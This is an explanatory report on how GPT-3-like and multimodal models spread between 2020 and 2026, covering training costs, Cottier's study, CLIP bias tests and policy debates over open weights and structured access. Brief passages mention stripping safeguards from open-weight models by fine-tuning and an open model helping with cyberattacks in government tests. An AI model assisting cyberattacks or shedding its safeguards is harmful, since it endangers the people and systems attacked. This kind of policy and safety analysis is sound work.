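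The definition leaves out mixtures of experts such as Wu Dao 2.0, as well as CLIP and DALL·E. It is also uncertain whether some models meet the 10^23 FLOP threshold, because Cottier's compute estimates could typically be off by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI puts GPT-NeoX-20B at 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold, whereas Cottier's summary gives 5.0 × 10^22. Epoch AI puts Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 10^24 FLOP, about 24 times the figure in Ding and Xiao's table.

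The table shows Epoch AI's compute figures for GPT-3 and some of the models that followed it.

| Model | Published | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | API access |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Aug. 2021 | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10^23 | API access |
| Gopher | Dec. 2021 | DeepMind | 6.3 × 10^23 | Paper |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Feb. 2022 | EleutherAI | 9.3 × 10^22 | Weights, code, data |
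| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | Paper |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Meta | 4.3 × 10^23 | Code; weights for approved researchers |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | 3.7 × 10^23 | Weights |

Publication dates and model designs come from the developers' papers, while the costs, delays and causes in the study are mostly Cottier's own estimates. He gives many of them a 90% interval, a range that he judges 90% likely to contain the true value. These intervals often span a factor of ten. In the notes to his database, Cottier warns that it is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources.

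### A better model after seven months, a downloadable one after two years

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and is clearly better than GPT-3, but DeepMind did not announce it for another year.

The seven months run from GPT-3's publication to the end of training for DeepMind's model, which makes DeepMind look faster than it was. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished training its model fourteen months after OpenAI did. The two papers were published about eighteen months apart.

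Outsiders first got access to the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 in May 2022, when Meta offered its replication, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied and had published relevant work. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people were eligible (90% interval: 200 to 3,000). Other developers had already produced nine GPT-3-like models by changing the published method in some way, but none had made the weights widely available. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July.

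Two years is probably an underestimate of the time needed to match GPT-3. OPT-175B barely met Cottier's standard for a replication on 14 tests, but people who had used both it and GPT-3 complained that it was much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely well below GPT-3 overall. He later wrote that if he were starting again, he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

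### What it cost to train GPT-3 and OPT-175B

| Cottier's estimate (90% interval) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

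The second row is the least certain. Cottier relied on intuition and one researcher's opinion to assume that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run.

Better hardware explains much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and Meta used A100s, with a peak of 312 trillion. Meta also reported higher utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves in practice: 47%, compared with 21% for GPT-3. With Epoch AI's compute figures, this works out as follows:

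GPT-3: (3.1 × 10^23) / (1.25 × 10^14 × 0.21) ≈ 1.2 × 10^10 seconds, or 3.3 million GPU-hours

OPT-175B: (4.3 × 10^23) / (3.12 × 10^14 × 0.47) ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 seconds, or 0.8 million GPU-hours

Meta therefore needed about a quarter of the GPU time, even though its run involved more computation. The rest of the fall in cost presumably comes from a lower price per GPU-hour in Cottier's estimates. Developers may measure utilisation differently, so this split is rough.

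In March 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which made it possible to reduce training compute further. Cottier calculates that a model of only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3. Training it would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used for GPT-3. Meta had already trained OPT-175B when the rule was published.

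### Compute first, expertise second

Rethink Priorities names access to compute as the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that compute costs 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind (90% interval: 3 to 81 times). Data is cheap by comparison. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000. Methods were not a major obstacle either, because developers published most of them.

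The second obstacle was finding people who could run such a training job. A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one GPU, so engineers have to divide it among many, use them all efficiently and diagnose failures in training. Researchers told Cottier that this work suits university groups badly because it requires different skills from a doctoral student's and brings little academic credit.

Expertise and money can partly replace each other. Cottier describes the trade-off with a simple model, which amounts to this:

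Q = (B / c) × U / (K × D)

Q is the compute of the final run, B is the budget, and c is the list price per operation of renting an A100 running at peak speed. U is the utilisation, K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, and D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays. At the prices Cottier used, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would cost about $0.8 million if nothing were wasted.

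With a budget of $1 million, U / (K × D) must therefore be at least 0.82. A team could reach this by running at 50% utilisation, using only as much compute for tests as for the final run, and owning its hardware at 30% of the rental price, since 0.5 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.83. In 2022 only the leading laboratories could do all three. With $10 million, the ratio only has to reach 0.082. A team could then run at 30% utilisation, spend four times the final run's compute on tests and failures, and rent its GPUs at 63% of the list price, since 0.3 / (5 × 0.63) = 0.095. Cottier thinks four people with two years' experience between them could do this. He is 70% confident that these conclusions are roughly right.

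The ranking of compute over expertise is therefore less clear-cut than it sounds, because a skilled team needs less compute. Nearly all the cases are also projects that succeeded, so they show what building such a model takes but are a poor guide to what stops other organisations from building one. To learn that, someone would have to study organisations that tried and gave up, or never tried.

### Publicity, sponsors and open tools

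Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up the spread of similar models. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately plain style and published it without its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with API access posted examples on Twitter of the model writing software.

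DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but had not fully grasped how much making a model larger would improve it. Google had used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train a chatbot, Meena, four months before GPT-3 appeared. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 brought forward both laboratories' work on large language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge made the difference. A senior DeepMind researcher told him only that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

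Smaller groups depended on sponsors. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let EleutherAI use its GPUs for free because it wanted to have them tested and to learn what customers training large models would need. French research agencies contributed €3 million for training BLOOM on a public supercomputer. Cottier found no GPT-3-like model that a university, volunteer group or state laboratory had developed alone. The developers were companies with more than $10 million or partnerships that included such a company.

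Free software was the third factor that helped models spread faster. OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which several teams had also used or copied in 2021.

### The diffusion cascade

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, others can build an equivalent, because publications about similar models gradually supply what they lack. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". He rates the importance of four ingredients on a scale of 1 to 5: software tools (5), details of methods in papers (4), smaller models (3) and datasets (3).

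OPT-175B, for example, relied on software and data that other groups had published. Nvidia published Megatron-LM in 2019 and later added advice on training with thousands of GPUs. EleutherAI used the software for GPT-NeoX-20B and copied settings from the GPT-3 paper, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. It also assembled and published The Pile, a large text collection. Meta then trained OPT-175B with Megatron-LM and part of The Pile, and published its own training code.

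Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished its model two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months) and Meta two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). He also estimates that having to build its own dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks, and that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, based on a few projects. The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is plausible, however, because a large company can write code that a volunteer group would have to wait for others to publish. By the same reasoning, the cascade helped DeepMind and Google little.

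The cascade was stronger for image-text models because OpenAI had released CLIP's weights as well as its methods. LAION could therefore use CLIP to select training data for CLIP's successors. Nobody outside OpenAI could use GPT-3's weights in a similar way.

### Does compute explain why CLIP was easier to copy?

Cottier suggested DALL·E as a subject for later research but did not study any image-text models. His main finding can still be tested on CLIP. OpenAI trained the best version on 256 V100s for 12 days, and a day has 86,400 seconds. OpenAI did not state the utilisation; if it was 30%, the training compute was

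256 × 12 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

GPT-3 took about thirty times as much compute. Counting the operations per image-text pair, as was done for the OpenCLIP models, gives a lower total of 6.7 × 10^21 operations. By that count, GPT-3 would have taken 47 times as much compute, and utilisation would have been 20%, close to the 21% reported for GPT-3 on the same chips.

The table compares this result with those of other models. The figures for the two CLIP models and Stable Diffusion are calculated from GPU time, assuming 30% utilisation, and the others come from counts of operations or from Epoch AI.

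| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 took |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best vision transformer | 1.0 × 10^22 | 31 times as much |
| CLIP, largest ResNet | 3.5 × 10^22 | 9 times |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 8 times |
| DALL·E | 4 × 10^22 | 8 times |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 × 10^22 | 6 times |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9.3 × 10^22 | 3 times |

GPT-NeoX-20B shows roughly what a volunteer group with donated hardware could train in a single run by early 2022. All the image-text models in the table took less compute than GPT-NeoX-20B, and GPT-3 took more, so compute explains a good deal of the difference. But CLIP's successors needed sponsors just as much. Cherti and colleagues used up to 1,520 sponsored A100s at a time.

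By the end of 2022, however, total compute alone no longer explained what slowed the spread of models. The OpenCLIP study used 1.06 million A100-hours across its 29 runs, more than the 0.8 million that Meta needed for the final run of OPT-175B. So a partnership of volunteers and universities could get enough GPU time to train a model of GPT-3's size, if it had been able to use the time as efficiently as Meta did.

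Smaller models also take less expertise to train. CLIP's best version has about 430 million parameters, which take up less than one gigabyte at two bytes each. Each GPU can hold a complete copy and work on its own share of the images, and ordinary free software combines the results. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so it has to be split among many GPUs, which requires scarce expertise.

Failed training runs also cost less with small models. When training of the larger OpenCLIP models broke down, the team could try several remedies, which a group with only enough money for one attempt at a model like GPT-3 could not do. Beaumont also reports that a much shorter run of the largest design, ViT-g/14, reached 68% on ImageNet after only 10,000 GPU-hours.

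CLIP took little compute partly because of when it was trained. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute before 2020, but the largest language models then came to use far more. The largest models have since combined vision and language. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal model from 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as CLIP. Copying a leading multimodal model from scratch is now harder than copying GPT-3 was in 2022.

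### What an organisation can do and what it does

Cottier attributes EleutherAI's failure to replicate GPT-3 to a shortage of GPUs. One can object that the group could have trained a full-size model and chose not to. It had some of the necessary skill, as it reached 38% utilisation on A100s. It also made deliberate choices about its models, weighing the advantages and risks of each publication, and never had a policy of releasing everything.

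The testimony in the study suggests the opposite. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that compute had become the bottleneck and that the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. He later put the chance that the team had the necessary talent at 40–50%, and Cottier thought even this was too high. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group worked entirely in public, so that anyone could follow a project and join in. This makes the group unusually easy to study, because most companies leave no such record of what they tried and abandoned.

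Google is a clearer case of an organisation that could have built such a model and did not. A former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources for a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether they would have made it a priority. An organisation's lack of a model is therefore weak evidence that it could not build one. An estimate of how many organisations could train a certain kind of model gives, at best, an upper limit on how many have done so, since some may choose not to. A list of published models gives a lower limit, since some models may not be released.

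### How two of Cottier's forecasts turned out

Cottier's guess that about 20 more organisations would develop GPT-3-like models by August 2024 was about right. Epoch AI's table of language models lists 16 developers that first trained a model with more than 10^23 FLOP between September 2022 and August 2024, counting joint projects once and leaving out adaptations of other developers' models. They include Anthropic, Alibaba, Mistral AI, Apple, Saudi Aramco and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Several of their models are mixtures of experts, which Cottier's definition excludes, but the table is also incomplete.

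He was also 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less. In all nine of his cases the developers had described the model's architecture, training process and settings. Only months later, in March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its best model, without disclosing its size, architecture or training data. Other companies also began to disclose less. *Compute-intensive models*, a database from Epoch AI, gives a training compute of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, from 2025. The database's compilers had to work this out from the size of the computing cluster, the training time and the company's remarks about an earlier model.

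In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model trained with about 16 times as much compute as GPT-3. But it did not release the weights of GPT-5, its best model at the time. So the forecast has held for the strongest models, but not for every model the leading companies make.

Cottier expected at least one well-funded developer to react to this secrecy by staying within a year of the leaders and deliberately releasing its models. Meta came close to that in July 2024, when it published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, sixteen months after GPT-4's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained the model with nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

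## The early debate on oversight, 2021–2023

The number of organisations holding capable models grew quickly after 2021, and writers on AI policy disagreed about whether this was bad. Some argued that every additional holder makes harmful uses harder to prevent, while others thought it more dangerous to leave the strongest models to a few companies. Most of the main proposals were written before Stable Diffusion became free to download in August 2022, so they rest partly on guesses about how many developers there would be.

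### The case against spread

A safeguard protects the public only if every holder of a comparable model keeps it. If nine developers refuse to help with fraud and a tenth does not, a fraudster will go to the tenth. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), describes how safeguards can be lost when a model's weights are published. Ordinary users can't retrain a large model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the altered version for others to run.

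Release is also permanent, and Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives two reasons why this matters. Developers are bad at forecasting how people will use a technology, so they may want to withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Recipients can also pass a file on, so giving it only to trustworthy people doesn't guarantee that it stays with them.

One careful laboratory cannot stop capable models from spreading by withholding its own. OpenAI withheld DALL·E's transformer, but the developers of CogView published a comparable model less than five months after DALL·E's announcement. Bommasani and colleagues answer the excuse "if we don't build this, someone else will" by arguing that people can have good reasons not to build something they object to, whatever others do. But they concede that even one company going ahead puts those that refrain at a disadvantage, so restraint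 has to be collective.

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues answered the case against spread mainly by considering who gains from a release. A government that wants to run a large disinformation campaign can probably train its own model, so publishing one adds little to its power. Release makes a difference to people who can use a model but could not build one, and Bommasani and colleagues expected such people to produce spam, fake reviews and cheating. They judged the benefits to be greater than these harms, because the few teams able to build the models could not think of every good use or every test. This argument was reasonable for the models of the time, but it weakens as models improve, because a group that could never train a model may gain serious capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, by downloading one. The cost of running the largest models still prevents some of these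 groups from using them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had already warned against applying computer security's disclosure norms to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because defenders can then fix it. The same may not hold in AI, where a harmful use may have no fix. The balance also depends on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway, since secrecy achieves little if they would.

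Researchers now usually ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed models. Tse and colleagues point out that the method can miss cumulative risk, because a series of releases can each add very little risk but together add a lot.

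### What OpenAI found when it tested CLIP

Developers may not know what their own models can do. Users of CLIP, for example, type in their own categories, so they can use it for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), most of them at OpenAI, tested some of these uses in *Evaluating CLIP*.

Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP about 8,000 photographs of celebrities and a list of names. The best version, ViT-L/14, picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000. Guessing would have given 1% and 0.1%. CLIP had learned the names from captions on the web. Specialised face recognition systems did much better, but they need training for the task. OpenAI had not released ViT-L/14, but RN50x4, which was already online when the study appeared, scored 52.8% on the shorter list. The result is weak evidence of how well CLIP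 would recognise private individuals, who have far fewer captioned photographs on the web. The researchers expected better models to need fewer such photographs.

The second test used 10,000 photographs of faces from the FairFace dataset. CLIP could choose among 14 labels that combined seven racial categories with two sexes, so a suitable label was nearly always available. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The table shows how often CLIP chose one of the added labels.

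| Category in the dataset | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave non-human labels to Black people far more often than to anyone else, and crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

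Young people received many of the offensive labels, so the researchers added one more option, "child". Among people aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from changing the list of labels, which the user chooses.

A third test used official portraits of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. Among labels to which CLIP gave a probability of at least 4%, the most likely for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". The user of a model also sets this minimum, and when the researchers lowered it to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

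These percentages don't predict what would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose labels likely to provoke offensive answers. But the study is strong evidence that a good score on ImageNet reveals nothing about such behaviour. Both sides of the debate can also use the study. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests to sort faces by criminality, and OpenAI gave up that option when it published CLIP's weights. But people outside the company need a copy of a model to run such tests properly. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), which examined open copies of CLIP trained on LAION's data, reports that "criminal" was the top label for 21.2% of Black women's faces with a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and for 41.3% with one trained on 2 billion.

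### The case against concentration

Bommasani and colleagues were more worried about dependence on a few models. They called the process homogenisation and traced it through three stages. From the 1990s, developers used the same few learning algorithms for many tasks. After about 2010 they increasingly used the same network designs. With foundation models they began to use the same trained model, so that by 2021 nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of others. Everything built on one of these models inherits its defects as well as its improvements.

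Errors in a shared model differ from ordinary errors because they can recur wherever the model is used. In hiring, an applicant wrongly rejected by one of ten employers can try the other nine if each uses a different flawed method, but may be rejected by all ten if they use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it.

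Shared data can have a similar effect even when the models differ. Many image classifiers trained on ImageNet learned to recognise cows partly by the green grass behind them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a follow-up led by Bommasani, found that sharing training data appears to make different systems fail the same people.

The argument also concerns who can do the research. Universities had benefited from the open publication of code and data, which the companies building foundation models were starting to abandon. Academics could train small models, but some abilities, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had appeared only in large ones. They could also study finished models such as BERT, but this might not teach them how to design better ones. Companies, meanwhile, had little reason to work on problems that poor people could not pay them to solve.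 Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the drug industry's neglect of malaria.

They also predicted that costs would keep rising until even start-ups struggled to compete with the largest technology companies. Costs did rise, but several start-ups kept up. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models included those of Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, none of which belonged to the technology giants named in 2021.

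The two cases are compatible, since they may apply to different models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the view that some models could enable serious misuse if their weights are open, others could concentrate a great deal of power if they stay closed, and some could be dangerous either way.

### Do more developers mean more variety?

Whether the spread of foundation models reduces homogenisation depends on how they spread. When a thousand organisations download the same weights, the number of different models does not rise. Defects may even last longer in open models because, as Tse and colleagues note, a correction only helps those who choose to install it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

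Training a new model from the same recipe can produce somewhat different biases. OpenCLIP's developers copied OpenAI's method and used data that LAION had filtered with CLIP itself. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison of models of equal size, each trained on 400 million pairs, in which the OpenCLIP model had the stronger gender bias and OpenAI's had the stronger racial bias. This variety is better than every model having the same faults, but it does little to solve the problem of bias.

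The largest test of the question uses language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Looking only at errors is sensible because two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
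| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Both effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. If this holds generally, competition to build better models will make them more alike.

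Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, the share of applicants with no interview at all would be

(1 − 0.25)^20 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Part of that difference is harmless, because any competent judges would agree that some applicants do not suit the job. The simulation therefore shows how similar the models' choices are, but not how many people they exclude unfairly.

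Other studies of this kind have the same difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping web data as one cause. But some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event will lead any sensible forecasters to err in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes more generally that the measured amount depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. The exact figures therefore deserve caution. Still, agreement on wrong answers was well above chance in nearly every pair of models that Kim and colleagues examined, so adding developers who use similar web data and training methods probably removes only part of the problem.

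### Publication norms

The mildest remedy was for developers to agree on norms for what to publish and when. OpenAI had tried delaying publication in February 2019 with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It first released a version with 124 million parameters and released the full model, with about 1.5 billion, only after eight months of testing for bias and preparing for possible misuse.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. A developer that chooses its own testers may favour friendly ones, and testers may keep quiet about faults for fear of losing access. The group also recommended that developers document each model's data and weaknesses, and that people who adapt a model be able to report defects to its developer. Hugging Face already encouraged such documentation, but few people filled it in.

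Customs work best among a small number of developers who care about one another's opinion. There were signs in 2021 that the group was already too large. When M6 appeared, Clark noted that the paper did not discuss bias or ethics. He thought this was typical of Chinese research organisations, though he asked readers for counterexamples. The same issue of his newsletter covered an executive at the face-swapping app Reface, who had heard from "shady organizations" after demonstrating a program that swaps whole bodies in videos. The executive wanted all companies making synthetic media to agree to mark their output. Such a pact fails if one capable company stays out. Open weights make it harder to enforce, because users can run a model without the marking software or retrain it to leave out the marks.

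The custom of staged release later spread to Z.AI, a developer in another country with no obligation to OpenAI or Stanford. In 2026 Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 first, then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. The custom did not become universal. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

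### Structured access

Shevlane thought that the debate about publication should focus on how people can use a model rather than on which information to release. A model is a file that people can copy, but a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Deciding which information to release works badly because there is often no amount that allows good uses while preventing bad ones. Microsoft's researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

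Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and applies two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. OpenAI permitted some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases individually. It could watch for violations and close accounts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these rules. The developer keeps the weights secret and can limit the number of queries, so customers can't easily collect enough answers to train a copy by distillation.

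Rules at the point of use can also be more precise than changes to the model. VentureBeat reported in late 2021 that OpenAI was studying filters for DALL·E. Aditya Ramesh, who worked on the model, said the company could remove every picture of a person from the training data, but that the model would then learn much less about the world. A filter on requests can block harmful pictures of people while allowing harmless ones.

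Shevlane answered the objection that this gives companies too much power by arguing that open release doesn't really share that power. Each user can do as they like with the model but has no say in what others do with it. Wide availability may also help those who are already powerful. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but the police still make the arrests, and an employee can't turn a surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that a central website could host models for developers too small to run such a service. This answers the objection only if someone actually takes the authority to set those rules away from the companies.

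Shevlane recognised that the scheme depends on no equally good model being available elsewhere without controls, since others who can easily reproduce a system can share it without the restrictions. This condition has held only for short periods. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released about four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

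Structured access thus gives defenders time, which can still be valuable if they use it to repair software before attackers get the same tools. That time is shrinking, according to an AISI warning reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The figures cover only cyber skills, although AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for general capabilities.

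Shevlane also hoped developers might one day build controls into models that run on the user's own computer, for example by making the weights useless if anyone changes them. Progress has been slow. Tse and colleagues cite work in which attackers recovered supposedly erased knowledge by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data has proved more durable, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

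### Measurement by governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI instead of calling in experts whenever something surprised them.

Whittlestone and Clark took the testing of face recognition systems as a precedent. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems worked less well for some sexes and skin types, and IBM improved its system in response. The following year the American standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred such systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to run continuously, so that officials would notice when a company's update made a product worse. They also suggested that governments could publish rankings to encourage companies to compete on fairness.

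Officials would also measure research by following scores on standard tests, counting papers by country and subject, and estimating the compute behind important results. Since more compute tends to produce a more capable language model, knowing who was using a lot of it would give early warning of who was about to have such a model. The proposal was to start with small pilot projects that answered a question some department already had, so that someone would use the findings.

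This plan requires developers' work to be visible, however many developers there are. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would examine what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. They allow an exception for some security matters, where companies might share information confidentially.

Governments took up the proposal's central idea. AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes "building scientific capability inside government", much as the proposal recommended. In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to build the capacity to monitor open models. The assumption about visibility has held up well for open-weight models. British and American officials could test Kimi K3 although its developer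 was in China, because the open weights that make such models hard to control also make them easy to examine.

The assumption failed for closed models. Companies stopped publishing the size and training compute of their best models, and customers can't test a model before its release. AISI therefore works directly with developers to test systems before wide use, which is more access than the footnote described. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that voluntary arrangements are not enough and that companies should be required to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, because otherwise someone could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Laws imposing such duties began to appear in 2023.

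### Public computing for research

The last proposal was meant to increase the number of developers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to pay for large computers that universities could use to build foundation models, much as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. In the United States, a planned National Research Cloud was a first step. Bommasani and colleagues also considered combining volunteers' computers, as the Folding@home project does to simulate proteins, but slow home internet connections would hinder the training of a large model.

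The plan assumed that computing power was the main obstacle and that public machines could keep pace with private ones. The first assumption was largely right. OpenCLIP's developers reproduced CLIP on a public computer in Germany, and BigScience trained BLOOM on one in France. But the leading companies' training runs soon grew far larger than these projects, and public computing did not enable universities to join the developers of the strongest models.

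Companies that publish weights have filled part of the gap. Researchers can now examine strong models they could never have afforded to train, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main benefits of open weights. But most of these releases leave out the training data and the full training process, so the old complaint that studying a finished model doesn't teach people to build a better one still applies.

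Bommasani and colleagues also expected universities and non-profits to set an example of careful development. OpenCLIP's developers documented their work unusually well, but LAION, a non-profit with university partners, published billions of links without first checking them against lists of known abuse images. A wider range of developers will have different aims, and some will be less careful than the companies they were supposed to improve on.

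## Who holds capable models, 2023–2026

CLIP could score how well a caption fitted a picture but could not answer questions about the picture. The strongest language models of 2022 could answer questions but accepted only text. Developers combined the two abilities in 2023, and by 2026 image understanding was an ordinary feature of general models, including several that anyone can download. From this point, multimodal models and language models largely spread together.

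### LLaVA: adding images to a language model

In April 2023, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University published a very cheap way to build a multimodal model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) describes LLaVA, whose only new part was a small layer connecting two existing models. These were CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA.

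CLIP normally reduces a whole picture to one embedding. Liu and colleagues took the numbers from an earlier point in the encoder, where each of the picture's 256 patches still has its own list. The connecting layer is a single matrix, W, which converts the list z for each patch into a list h of the length that the language model uses for words:

h = W × z

The language model then processes the converted patches as if they were 256 extra words alongside the user's question. W has only about five million weights when used with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

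Liu and colleagues first froze both large networks and trained only the connecting layer, W, on 595,000 pictures from Conceptual Captions, the dataset ViLBERT was trained on. The model had to describe each picture briefly, and the caption served as the right answer. This took four hours on eight A100 GPUs. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 longer exchanges about pictures, which took another ten hours. The two stages took 112 GPU-hours in total, compared with the roughly 74,000 that OpenAI had used, on older chips, to train the best CLIP model.

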